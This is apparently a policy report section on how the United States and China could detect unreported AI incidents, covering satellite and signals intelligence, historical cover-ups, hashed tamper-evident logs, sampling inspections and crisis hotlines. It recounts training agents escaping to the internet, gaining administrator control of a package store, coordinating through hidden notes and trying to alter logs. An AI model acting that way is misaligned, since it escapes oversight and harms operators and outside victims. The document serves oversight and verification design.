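National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another state, such as satellites and the interception of signals. They served arms control well because missile silos and submarines are large and take years to build. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to interfere with each other's national technical means. Analysts can use satellite images to find a data centre and estimate its power use from its cooling equipment, but the images do not show what a model is doing inside it. If activity at a large Chinese data centre suddenly dropped, the operator might be containing an escaped agent, replacing faulty chips or saving electricity.

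Interception is more promising, because people talk to each other during an emergency. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, Moscow at first said the aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. Japan had recorded the pilot's radio messages, and on 6 September the United States played them at the United Nations and the Soviet government admitted that its forces had stopped the flight. An AI accident could likewise produce a burst of calls between a laboratory and a ministry, or traffic from an AI agent to a server that an intelligence agency already watches.

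An agency might pick up such messages within hours, but it has to be listening to the right people, and encryption may let it learn only that they spoke. A government that expects to be overheard can stage a conversation or keep the real one off the phone. Intercepts also arrive in fragments, so a remark like "We lost control of it for an hour" could be about an AI agent or a cooling pump. The agency will not want to reveal its source, so officials may be convinced that an incident happened but have no evidence they can show the other government.

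### The fallout that reached Sweden

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but did not tell the world or most of their own citizens about the accident. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres away. His colleagues first suspected a leak in their own reactors and sent hundreds of staff out of the plant.

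They then found contamination on the ground outside, and other Swedish sites reported the same. The mixture of radioactive elements pointed to a reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials in Moscow that day but got no confirmation. At about nine that evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences saying an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor. This was nearly 68 hours after the explosion and about half a day after the alarm in Sweden.

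The Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl with equipment installed to protect its own workers, not to monitor the Soviet Union. The chemistry of the fallout identified the kind of accident, and the weather showed where to look. A Finnish station had measured raised radiation the previous evening, but no international alarm followed, so detecting fallout is not enough unless somebody acts on the reading. Landsat 5, an American civilian satellite, photographed Chernobyl on 29 April, by which time analysts knew what they were looking for.

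Physical evidence doesn't always lead to an admission. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia's state nuclear company denied responsibility.

### The anthrax that stayed in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet industrial city closed to foreigners. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock and people do catch it from infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records.

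Rumours reached the Russian émigré press later that year, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. American agencies believed that a military facility had released the spores, but outside experts disagreed. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to argue that contaminated meat was the cause, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government, found their explanation plausible. Satellites and rumours had led people to suspect a leak, but nobody could confirm it or rule it out from abroad.

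In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, told a newspaper that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. The team asked families where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and animals had died of anthrax along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away. Records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the release.

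The spores did not cross a border, so foreign instruments could not detect them. The proof came from evidence the government had failed to destroy, including tissue samples, and researchers could use it only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia let them in. Without that evidence and access, some people might still defend the meat explanation. An AI laboratory may destroy equivalent evidence without intending to deceive anyone. After the July attack, OpenAI preserved some of the files, then wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding whole systems. Wiping and rebuilding are ordinary good practice, but a laboratory that did not preserve files first would leave investigators without that evidence, even if they arrived fifteen days later rather than fifteen years.

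### Which AI incidents leave traces abroad

Radiation and infected passengers can cross borders even when a government doesn't want them to, but an AI incident leaves the country only if the system acts on a foreign computer, harms a foreigner or passes through a service that foreigners operate.

| Kind of incident | What remains outside the country | Who might find it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign network | Logins, commands and copied files in the victim's logs | The victim, within days or never |
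| Agents use public websites to store or swap information | Edits, accounts and page histories | Volunteers and site moderators |
| A model publishes malicious software | Copies in a public registry and on victims' machines | The registry or a security company, often within hours |
| Criminals use a model for fraud or fake images | Complaints, payments and the images | Police, banks and platforms |
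| Thieves take a model's weights | Possibly a copy for sale, otherwise nothing | Intelligence agencies, perhaps |
| An agent takes over its developer's own network | Usually nothing | Insiders |
| A military system fails at its own base | Usually nothing | Insiders, perhaps intercepted calls |

The trigger Triolo described to VOA, unauthorised access to websites in either country, mainly covers the first row. Governments could check a promise limited to such cases better than one about every serious incident, but the narrower promise would leave out what happened at OpenAI in the two months before the Hugging Face attack.

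In May, OpenAI agents in training left notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They fixed the flaws they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. A foreign government would have wanted to know about these events, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report in late August.

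Even so, a little evidence reached outsiders. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the package store, about the flaw its agents had exploited. A software maker that receives such a report has to write a fix, and the flaw may eventually appear on the public list of known flaws. Chinese law allows a laboratory to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer, so an American company could receive a bug report from Hangzhou that resulted from an AI agent's escape, although the report need not mention the agent. If one laboratory reported a run of unusual flaws, an analyst would have reason to ask how it was finding them. Deliberate security research would be an equally good explanation, and probably a more common one.

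A military unit is harder to observe, because it may write its own software and has no duty to tell a supplier anything. If an AI-controlled drone strays over another country's ship, the ship's radar will record it, but if the drone attacks its own crew at an inland test range, a foreign government will probably learn of it only from a witness or an intercepted phone call.

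## Checking the other side's records by agreement

A government can declare that its laboratories had few or no incidents in a given year, but its rival can't confirm this from abroad. To be believed, the government would have to open its companies' records to the rival, or to somebody the rival trusts. Those records contain the companies' most valuable secrets, so the government would want to show that no report is missing while revealing as little else as possible.

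### Proposals for checking limits on AI development

Researchers have mostly studied this problem for a different promise, to limit how countries develop AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to find out where a country's AI chips are, whether those chips are training a very large model, and whether a published test result comes from the model it is attributed to. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needed some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The ratings assume that governments everywhere are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of them. Washington and Beijing have shown no such determination, so the time estimates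 are best read as minimums.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the American institute RAND, sorted the methods into six layers. Three are technical:

- Security features inside AI chips log traces of what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips intercept the data that passes and compare it with the work the operator declared.
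- Sensors measure things like power use, while a separate, secured group of computers repeats part of the declared work to see if the results match.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues concluded that these could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

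*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would look for hidden chips through power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another party suspects. The draft also supports separate checking by the United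 States and China, so neither would depend on a shared body. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist and that verification could leak secrets.

### Which methods could check incident reports

None of these proposals is designed to detect missing incident reports, though some of the methods would help. Scher and Thiergart list incident reporting, but as a source of information about other risks. The estimates below are theirs, except for the last column.

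| Method | Feasibility and time to build | Use for checking incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with staff | High, under 1 year | Could reveal an incident and who decided not to report it |
| Whistleblower protection | High, under 1 year | The same, if somebody comes forward |
| Register of chips and their locations | High, under 1 year | Shows where unlogged activity could take place |
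| Comparing declared computing with the total available | Medium, under 1 year | Finds large unlogged activity, but not small |
| Logs of what AI systems do | Medium, 1–5 years | Could reveal an incident directly |
| Secure history of each model's versions | Medium, 1–3 years | Shows which model was running |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium, 1–6 years | Somewhere to examine logs without leaking them |
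| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High, 1–2 years | None |

The last row shows how a country could pass a strict inspection and still conceal incidents. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. If inspectors confirm that the connections between small groups of chips are slow, they can be fairly sure that nobody is using the groups together for such training. But each group can still run an existing model, which may be enough for an AI agent to break into a hospital's network. The draft superintelligence agreement has the same gap, because it allows countries to keep using existing AI.

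Baker and colleagues limited their paper to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. That scope makes sense for a limit on development, but a serious incident could involve only a few machines for an afternoon.

### Fixing the logs before anyone asks for them

The most direct method is for developers to keep tamper-evident logs, which let an inspector detect any later change or deletion.

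1. The developer logs every agent run from start to finish, including the commands the agent gave and the computers it contacted.
2. Every hour, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the new records and sends it to the other government, along with the number of records it covers.
3. Every quarter, inspectors draw record numbers at random and the developer opens those records.
4. The inspectors check each record against the fingerprint and look for events that met the trigger.
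5. They compare any such events with the notifications that the other government received.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A common type has 64 characters whatever the file's length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The file also can't be reconstructed from its fingerprint. A rival could still guess the contents of a short, predictable record and check whether the fingerprints match, so the developer adds a secret random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint.

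The developer can prove that one record belongs to a batch without opening the whole batch. It computes a fingerprint for each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and continues pairing until one fingerprint remains, which it sends. For a batch of a million records, the proof consists of the record and 20 other fingerprints.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital in July and the company deletes the record in August. The other government already has the fingerprint of July's records, so the company can't produce a replacement that matches. The agreement would have to treat a missing record as a breach in itself, because otherwise a company could delete any damaging record and blame a disk failure.

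The fingerprint shows only that the log has not changed since the company sent it. A company could leave out a run before computing the fingerprint, or an agent could alter the log before then, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. A separate machine that the agent can't reach should therefore write the log. Inspectors could also give the recorded inputs to the same model and check whether it produces the recorded outputs. This is difficult because a model can respond differently to the same input, but Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the variation.

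Arms control researchers have proposed something similar for nuclear weapons. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme in which a state commits to a complete declaration at the start and reveals it in stages, as diplomacy and inspections proceed. The paper applies the idea to the possible disarmament of North Korea. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses linked commitments of this kind to track individual warheads as they move.

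A government could use the same method for its own list of incidents. In January it would send the other side a fingerprint of the full list, including incidents it isn't ready to disclose, and it would reveal the entries over the following years. If the list turned out to omit an incident the government had known about, the other side could prove the omission.

### How many records to open

Suppose that 5 per cent of the records contain an event that the government should have reported and didn't. The chance that 60 randomly chosen records all contain no such event is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one record that does. The size of the log hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample.

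The share of records that contain an incident matters a great deal.

| Share of records with an unreported incident | Chance that 60 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Real incidents are probably much rarer than any of these. Anthropic's July review found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each break-in took up one run, a random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 1 in 780 chance of including one. Inspectors would have needed to open about 89,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a company that routinely hides incidents, but very unlikely to catch one that hides a single disaster.

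Inspectors can improve their chances by choosing where to look. If the developer's alarms had flagged 200 runs, including the three break-ins, a sample of 60 from those would have found at least one about two times in three. But the developer controls the alarms and could set them to miss incidents.

It may be better to have a program search every record on the developer's premises, as Anthropic searched its own runs, and have inspectors test the program. They could plant 60 invented incidents in the log without telling the developer which they are. If the program missed 5 per cent of incidents, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 60. This would test the program only on the kinds of incident the inspectors thought of. Both sides would also need to examine the program's code.

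Inspectors must choose which records to sample after they have the fingerprints, or the developer could remove the chosen ones first. To keep either side from controlling the choice, each could commit to a secret random number, reveal it at the same time as the other, and use the sum to pick the records. Each record also has to cover a whole run, because an attack split into a hundred harmless-looking pieces could go unnoticed even if the sample included one of them. Even whole runs could show too little when agents work together, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

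### Logs that nobody declared

Sampling can't find a record the developer never logged. If a laboratory runs its riskiest agents on separate machines and sends no fingerprints for them, inspectors could open every declared record and find nothing wrong. They therefore have to compare the declared activity with everything the chips could have done.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared logs account for 6.5 million and inspectors accept that chips were idle or under repair for another 0.5 million, the operator has to explain the remaining 0.2 million. That is about 3 per cent of the total, equivalent to 278 chips running all month.

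Even a near-perfect match leaves room to hide an agent. Suppose the agent can run on one server with eight chips. That server uses 5,760 chip-hours over the month, or 0.08 per cent of the total. If inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent of the total, a dozen such servers could still run undeclared. By comparison, 2,000 chips working for three months would use 4.3 million chip-hours, 750 times as much as the single server uses in a month. The method therefore works much better for checking a limit on large projects than for detecting incidents.

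An operator can also disguise a hidden activity as extra work on a declared one. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator declares as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could give the same explanation for hidden work, so inspectors would have to test it by repeating part of the run in a data centre that both sides trust.

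All this works only if inspectors know about the data centre. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. But millions of chips are already in use, and to their knowledge nobody has tracked them centrally. The 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence agreement would leave much less room for hiding, but it would apply to every company and university in the coalition, which is a heavy burden to impose just to check incident reports.

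A Chinese or American company can also rent computers in a third country, so the check fails unless that country takes part. No log covers a criminal who runs a downloaded open-weight model on his own computers.

### Who opens the records

Each government would trust its own inspectors most, because they know what to look for and have no reason to overlook a violation. But they are the people the other government least wants reading its companies' records.

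A neutral state has fewer reasons to steal secrets, though the two sides may not agree on who is neutral. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 dealt with this by letting each side nominate two countries. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. Teams from the four countries watched ports for new weapons, but in 1956 the American-led command expelled them from the South, complaining that the North had obstructed their inspections. A neutral inspector for AI would also need experts who can read an agent's log, and most of them work for American or Chinese companies.

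An international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency can build expertise and apply the same rules to every country. Such a body takes years to set up, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Private auditors are available sooner, and the companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire some. But a company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, and Beijing is unlikely to trust a firm that an American laboratory pays. Washington would have the same doubts about an auditor that answers to the Chinese government.

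The most promising model is a joint agency like the one Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, have run since 1991, in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests a jointly governed secretariat for an agreement on declaring large training runs. It would receive tamper-evident records from laboratories and cloud companies, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when they did not match. A similar office could open the sampled incident records. The two governments would have to decide beforehand what happens when its American and Chinese staff disagree about what a record means.

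### Showing an incident without showing the model

Inspectors looking for unreported incidents don't need the model's weights, its training data or the company's plans, because they only need to know whether an agent did something that met the trigger. The developer could show them records in a closed room on its own premises, with their phones left outside, and black out irrelevant passages. If the inspectors think it has blacked out too much, they could ask a person both sides have approved to read the full record and answer yes or no on whether the trigger was met.

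According to Bucknall and colleagues, surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty could carry only certified sensors, whose resolution the treaty fixed in advance. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Daley calls the equivalent requirement for AI "filterability". The inspected side should be able to check what information the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore the rest. He says nobody knows yet whether this can work against a hostile state.

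Even the fingerprints could leak information, because the number of records shows how busy a laboratory is. Daley warns that a series of these counts could reveal the rhythm of its experiments, especially to a rival that combines them with satellite images and hiring data. A developer could hide its pace by adding blank records to bring every batch up to the same size. If half the records were blank, inspectors would have to open about twice as many to check the same number of real ones.

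The software used for checking carries the opposite risk, that the inspected side cheats the inspectors. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a country helping to build it could insert a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the software publicly and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Scher and Thiergart also consider letting an AI system do the inspecting. The two countries would build it together and let it read the sensitive material but release only its conclusion. They rate this as medium, with one to four years of work. A jailbreak could make the system miss an incident or reveal a secret, so the system would need to resist manipulation much better than the models they had studied.

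### Asking for access at short notice

Routine samples will miss some incidents, so an agreement could let a government ask for access to a particular site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive and can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours. Once they are inside, the country is allowed to cover equipment and documents unrelated to chemical weapons. No member is publicly known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

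A laboratory can wipe a server in minutes, so 108 hours would be far too long for digital evidence that exists only on the suspected machine. Delay matters much less if the other side already holds the fingerprints, because the laboratory can't alter a declared record without creating a mismatch. The notice period could therefore be several days for declared records and a few hours for undeclared machines. In both cases the laboratory should have to stop deleting data as soon as the request arrives.

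A yearly quota would keep either side from using such requests to explore the other's laboratories, but the right number can't be calculated. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Both sides expected doubtful cases because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

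A few visits could be enough for AI if inspectors use other evidence to choose where to go. A missing log, a large gap in the records of computing use or an intrusion traced to a company's servers would each be a good reason to request a visit.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute about measuring underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, but the American government later argued that it could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough and accused Moscow of probably breaking the limit. The Soviet side favoured measuring tests from a distance by their seismic waves. But because of differences in the rock, an explosion of a given size produced a stronger signal at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than at the American one in Nevada, so a legal Soviet test could look too large.

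American officials preferred to put a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The method required sending Americans with equipment to a secret Soviet site.

In May 1988 the two governments agreed to try out the methods together. Soviet scientists took measurements at a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did so at a test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The experiment let each side examine the other's equipment and compare the results before relying on them. In June 1990 the two countries signed new rules that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the treaty took effect that December.

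However, it tested only the measurement of explosions that both sides knew about, and did not help find secret ones. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the treaty took effect, so Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under it. We can't tell how well the arrangement would have worked if the two sides had disputed a result.

An AI version could be much cheaper. An American and a Chinese laboratory would each run agents in a closed network, where a third team would stage several break-ins, some with falsified logs. Each country's inspectors would then apply the fingerprint and sampling scheme to the other's records. The organisers would publish how many break-ins the inspectors found, how many false alarms they raised, and what they learned about the models beyond what was permitted. Bucknall and colleagues judge joint research on verification to be less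 risky than building shared infrastructure or running joint evaluations. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent announced in November could be an opportunity to arrange this.

### Spying, military sites and delay

The most serious objection is that inspections can be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. A Chinese official who refuses American inspectors can cite that case, and Coe and Vaynman's trade-off explains why he might refuse even with nothing to hide. Daley adds that fear of spying can start a cycle. A government restricts access, which leaves more doubt, and critics in the other country use that doubt to demand still more access.

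The best reply is that checking incident logs requires much less access than checking a limit on development. Inspectors can read a few dozen records in a closed room without seeing a chip, and the developer knows which records they have seen. Governments already spy on each other's laboratories, so what matters is how much more an inspection would reveal. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because laboratories would least like to open their records of serious incidents. An agreement could limit inspectors to reporting that an event met the trigger and what harm it may have done abroad, but they would still remember the rest of what they read.

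Both governments will also want to exclude military sites. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. Neither side will want a rival to study such systems. But excluding military sites would tempt companies to move risky work to an exempt building.

Rivals have accepted inspectors at military sites before, when they valued the arms limit enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet teams visited each other's missile bases. If Washington and Beijing won't go that far, each could still declare the total computing power at its exempt sites without saying what it does there. The other would then notice if those sites' share of the country's computing power rose from 5 to 40 per cent. Military units could also send digital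 fingerprints of their logs and keep the logs sealed. If the two governments agreed ten years later to investigate an accident, they could at least check that nobody had rewritten the logs. The regular nil report should say that it covers civilian systems only.

The last objection is that these methods may take too long to develop. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested, and several of Scher and Thiergart's estimates run to five or six years even with strong political support. AI systems could change faster than inspectors can prepare. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the system that monitors the global ban on nuclear tests, and he argues that this would be too slow for AI. He proposes short, repeated trials, starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

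Fingerprints can be introduced before the other measures. They need no new chips, and Scher and Thiergart call software audit trails a standard tool. A developer could begin with its most capable agents within months, and its government could add the inspections later. Records from the first year would then still be useful in the fifth. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* similarly argues that a state which commits to its warhead records early could later demonstrate their history.

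Starting early also gives some protection if relations worsen. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, this effectively ended the treaty's inspections and notifications, although Russia continued to observe the warhead limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. China or the United States could likewise stop admitting inspectors at any time, but the other side would keep the fingerprints it had already received.

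## Building confidence and responding to a suspected unreported incident

As far as is publicly known, in late 2026 Washington and Beijing were neither notifying each other of AI incidents nor letting each other's inspectors see company records. Lee and Hedlin point out that companies in both countries do not yet supply the information a notification channel would carry. The two governments can still meet, rehearse, publish what they know and send messages through intermediaries. A few of these measures might make a government more willing to report an incident, and others improve what each side knows about the other. Some only keep an accident from looking like an attack, which could prevent a war but doesn't reveal an unreported incident.

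### Hotline calls between Washington and Beijing

In April 1998 the United States and China announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. They agreed on the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces in 2008, after years of negotiation, and set up a line for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis.

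| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999, American planes bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001, a US Navy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016, a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them |
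| 2020, China fears that Trump will provoke a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary could reach his counterpart |
| 2023, the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the Defense Telephone Link |

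Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001, but for 2001 Freeman and McFarland mention only the ambassador's call.

In the call that worked, one government offered reassurance to another that feared an attack. In 2023 Washington wanted to discuss something China had done, and the Chinese defence ministry said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for talking. One success is weak evidence, but it suggests that Beijing would readily take a call warning it about an American agent in a Chinese power grid. It would be slower to take the call that a suspected unreported incident requires, which would ask whether an agent in an American power grid was Chinese.

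Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which an early explanation would waste. Officials below the top have little authority to speak until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An official who talked to Americans on his own initiative could also be accused of foreign influence. This last reason is the most serious for AI, because the people who know what an agent did are engineers and regulators who rank far below the top leadership.

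A written line might help with that. Ruhl (2024) argued for a dedicated line in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published soon after the two governments' AI talks in Geneva. Freeman and McFarland take up another of his ideas, a text-only line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. A junior officer could do that without committing the government to anything. The acknowledgement would be dated, so the government could not later claim that it had never received the question.

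### The maritime talks

Officers from both armed forces have also met since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They review encounters after the event, so the talks don't depend on someone answering a phone during a crisis, but they have still broken down more than once. In 2020 the Americans accused the Chinese officers of failing to attend, and the Chinese said the Americans had tried to force the agenda, according to South China Morning Post's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume* (2021). The two sides met by video in December 2021. Beijing suspended the talks in protest after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in April 2024, in Hawaii, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

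During the gap in talks, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many dangerous approaches to American and allied surveillance planes. Neither government could have hidden these encounters, but for more than two years they had no regular meeting to discuss them. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) reports that when the talks resumed, officials reviewed the safety-related events of the previous few years.

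The talks were going well in 2026. Officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), which does not mention AI. A separate group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed adding channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

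An AI dialogue would probably follow the same pattern, running for years in calm periods and stopping when Beijing wanted to protest about something else. Freeman and McFarland therefore recommend quiet meetings that are less attractive to cancel. They note that American and Chinese officials kept talking from the 1950s until 1971, though neither government recognised the other. They also suggest that Washington appoint a non-political coordinator who would stay on when administrations change.

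### What other measures can change

The table compares seven measures that need neither self-reporting nor inspection.

| Measure | Would it make reporting more attractive? | What would anyone learn? | Would it prevent misreading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exchanges between officials | Hardly | How well the other side can detect incidents | Yes |
| Joint exercises | Hardly | Who answers, and how fast | Yes |
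| Shared test methods | No | How to find one's own incidents | A little |
| One-sided disclosure | Perhaps, over years | The receiving side learns, the disclosing side doesn't | Yes |
| Warnings between companies | Yes, for companies | Victims learn, governments may not | Yes |
| Expert dialogues | No | Background, rarely incidents | Yes |
| A third country or UN body as relay | Only if the relay can act on what it hears | Little | Yes |

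Regular exchanges would show each government how well the other understands the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that American officials can't take their Chinese counterparts' word that they test for a danger, but can often tell in conversation whether they have thought seriously about it. This could help an analyst interpret a quarter without notifications. If Chinese officials can't explain how a laboratory would notice an escaped agent, ignorance is a more likely explanation for the lack of notifications.

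In an exercise, two teams respond to an invented incident and time each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly runs such exercises under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. An AI exercise might show that a message from Washington takes two days to reach anyone in Beijing who can read an agent's log, and both sides could fix that before a real incident. It would also give Washington a normal response time to compare with later delays. But a government has nothing to hide in an exercise, so a prompt answer there doesn't show that it would answer promptly about an incident it wanted to conceal.

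Sharing test methods would help with incidents that the other government doesn't know about. MacCarthy, a Georgetown University academic, compares it to how Washington and Moscow worked together on techniques for verifying arms control, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. However, sharing some tests also helps a rival build the capability being tested. Sheehan suggests favouring techniques that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

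A government can also disclose its own incidents without asking for anything in return. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who believes Americans can influence Beijing considerably by being candid about such incidents and how they respond to them. The center also favors publishing American research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing, partly because Chinese developers might build it into their own models.

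Disclosure of this kind might gradually persuade Chinese officials that reporting an incident won't do serious damage. But they will also notice that U.S. state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, the company that disclosed, over the Hugging Face attack, which the center acknowledges. A manager at an AI company in Hangzhou could reasonably conclude that admitting an incident invites prosecution.

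Companies can warn each other faster than governments can. An engineer who finds his laboratory's agent in a foreign company's network can write to that company's security team the same day, and has reason to because the victim may find the agent anyway. Trade restrictions can block this kind of contact. In 2019 FIRST, an international association of computer emergency teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls. Companies and agencies may also choose to accuse publicly rather than warn privately. Xiao describes how a Chinese vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally.

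Unofficial dialogues between experts, often called Track II, have lasted longer than most official ones. Brookings has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years. Before the May summit, two Americans held quiet preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, which Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe as building relationships and testing ways to frame the problem. Such contacts can also pass on official warnings. In 2020, retired officers and academics told the Pentagon about Chinese fears of an American attack, which helped prompt Milley's reassuring call. But academics will seldom know about a secret AI accident, and any who did would take a serious risk by mentioning it.

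If the direct line failed, a third country could carry messages, as Switzerland does between the United States and Iran, but it could pass on only what it received. A UN body might change a government's incentives if it could investigate a report or warn other countries when the government refused to answer, as the WHO can with disease. China might find a UN body easier to accept than an American-led one, but no such body exists for AI. The network of AI safety institutes that governments launched in 2024 did not include China.

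### How much to expect from the dialogue

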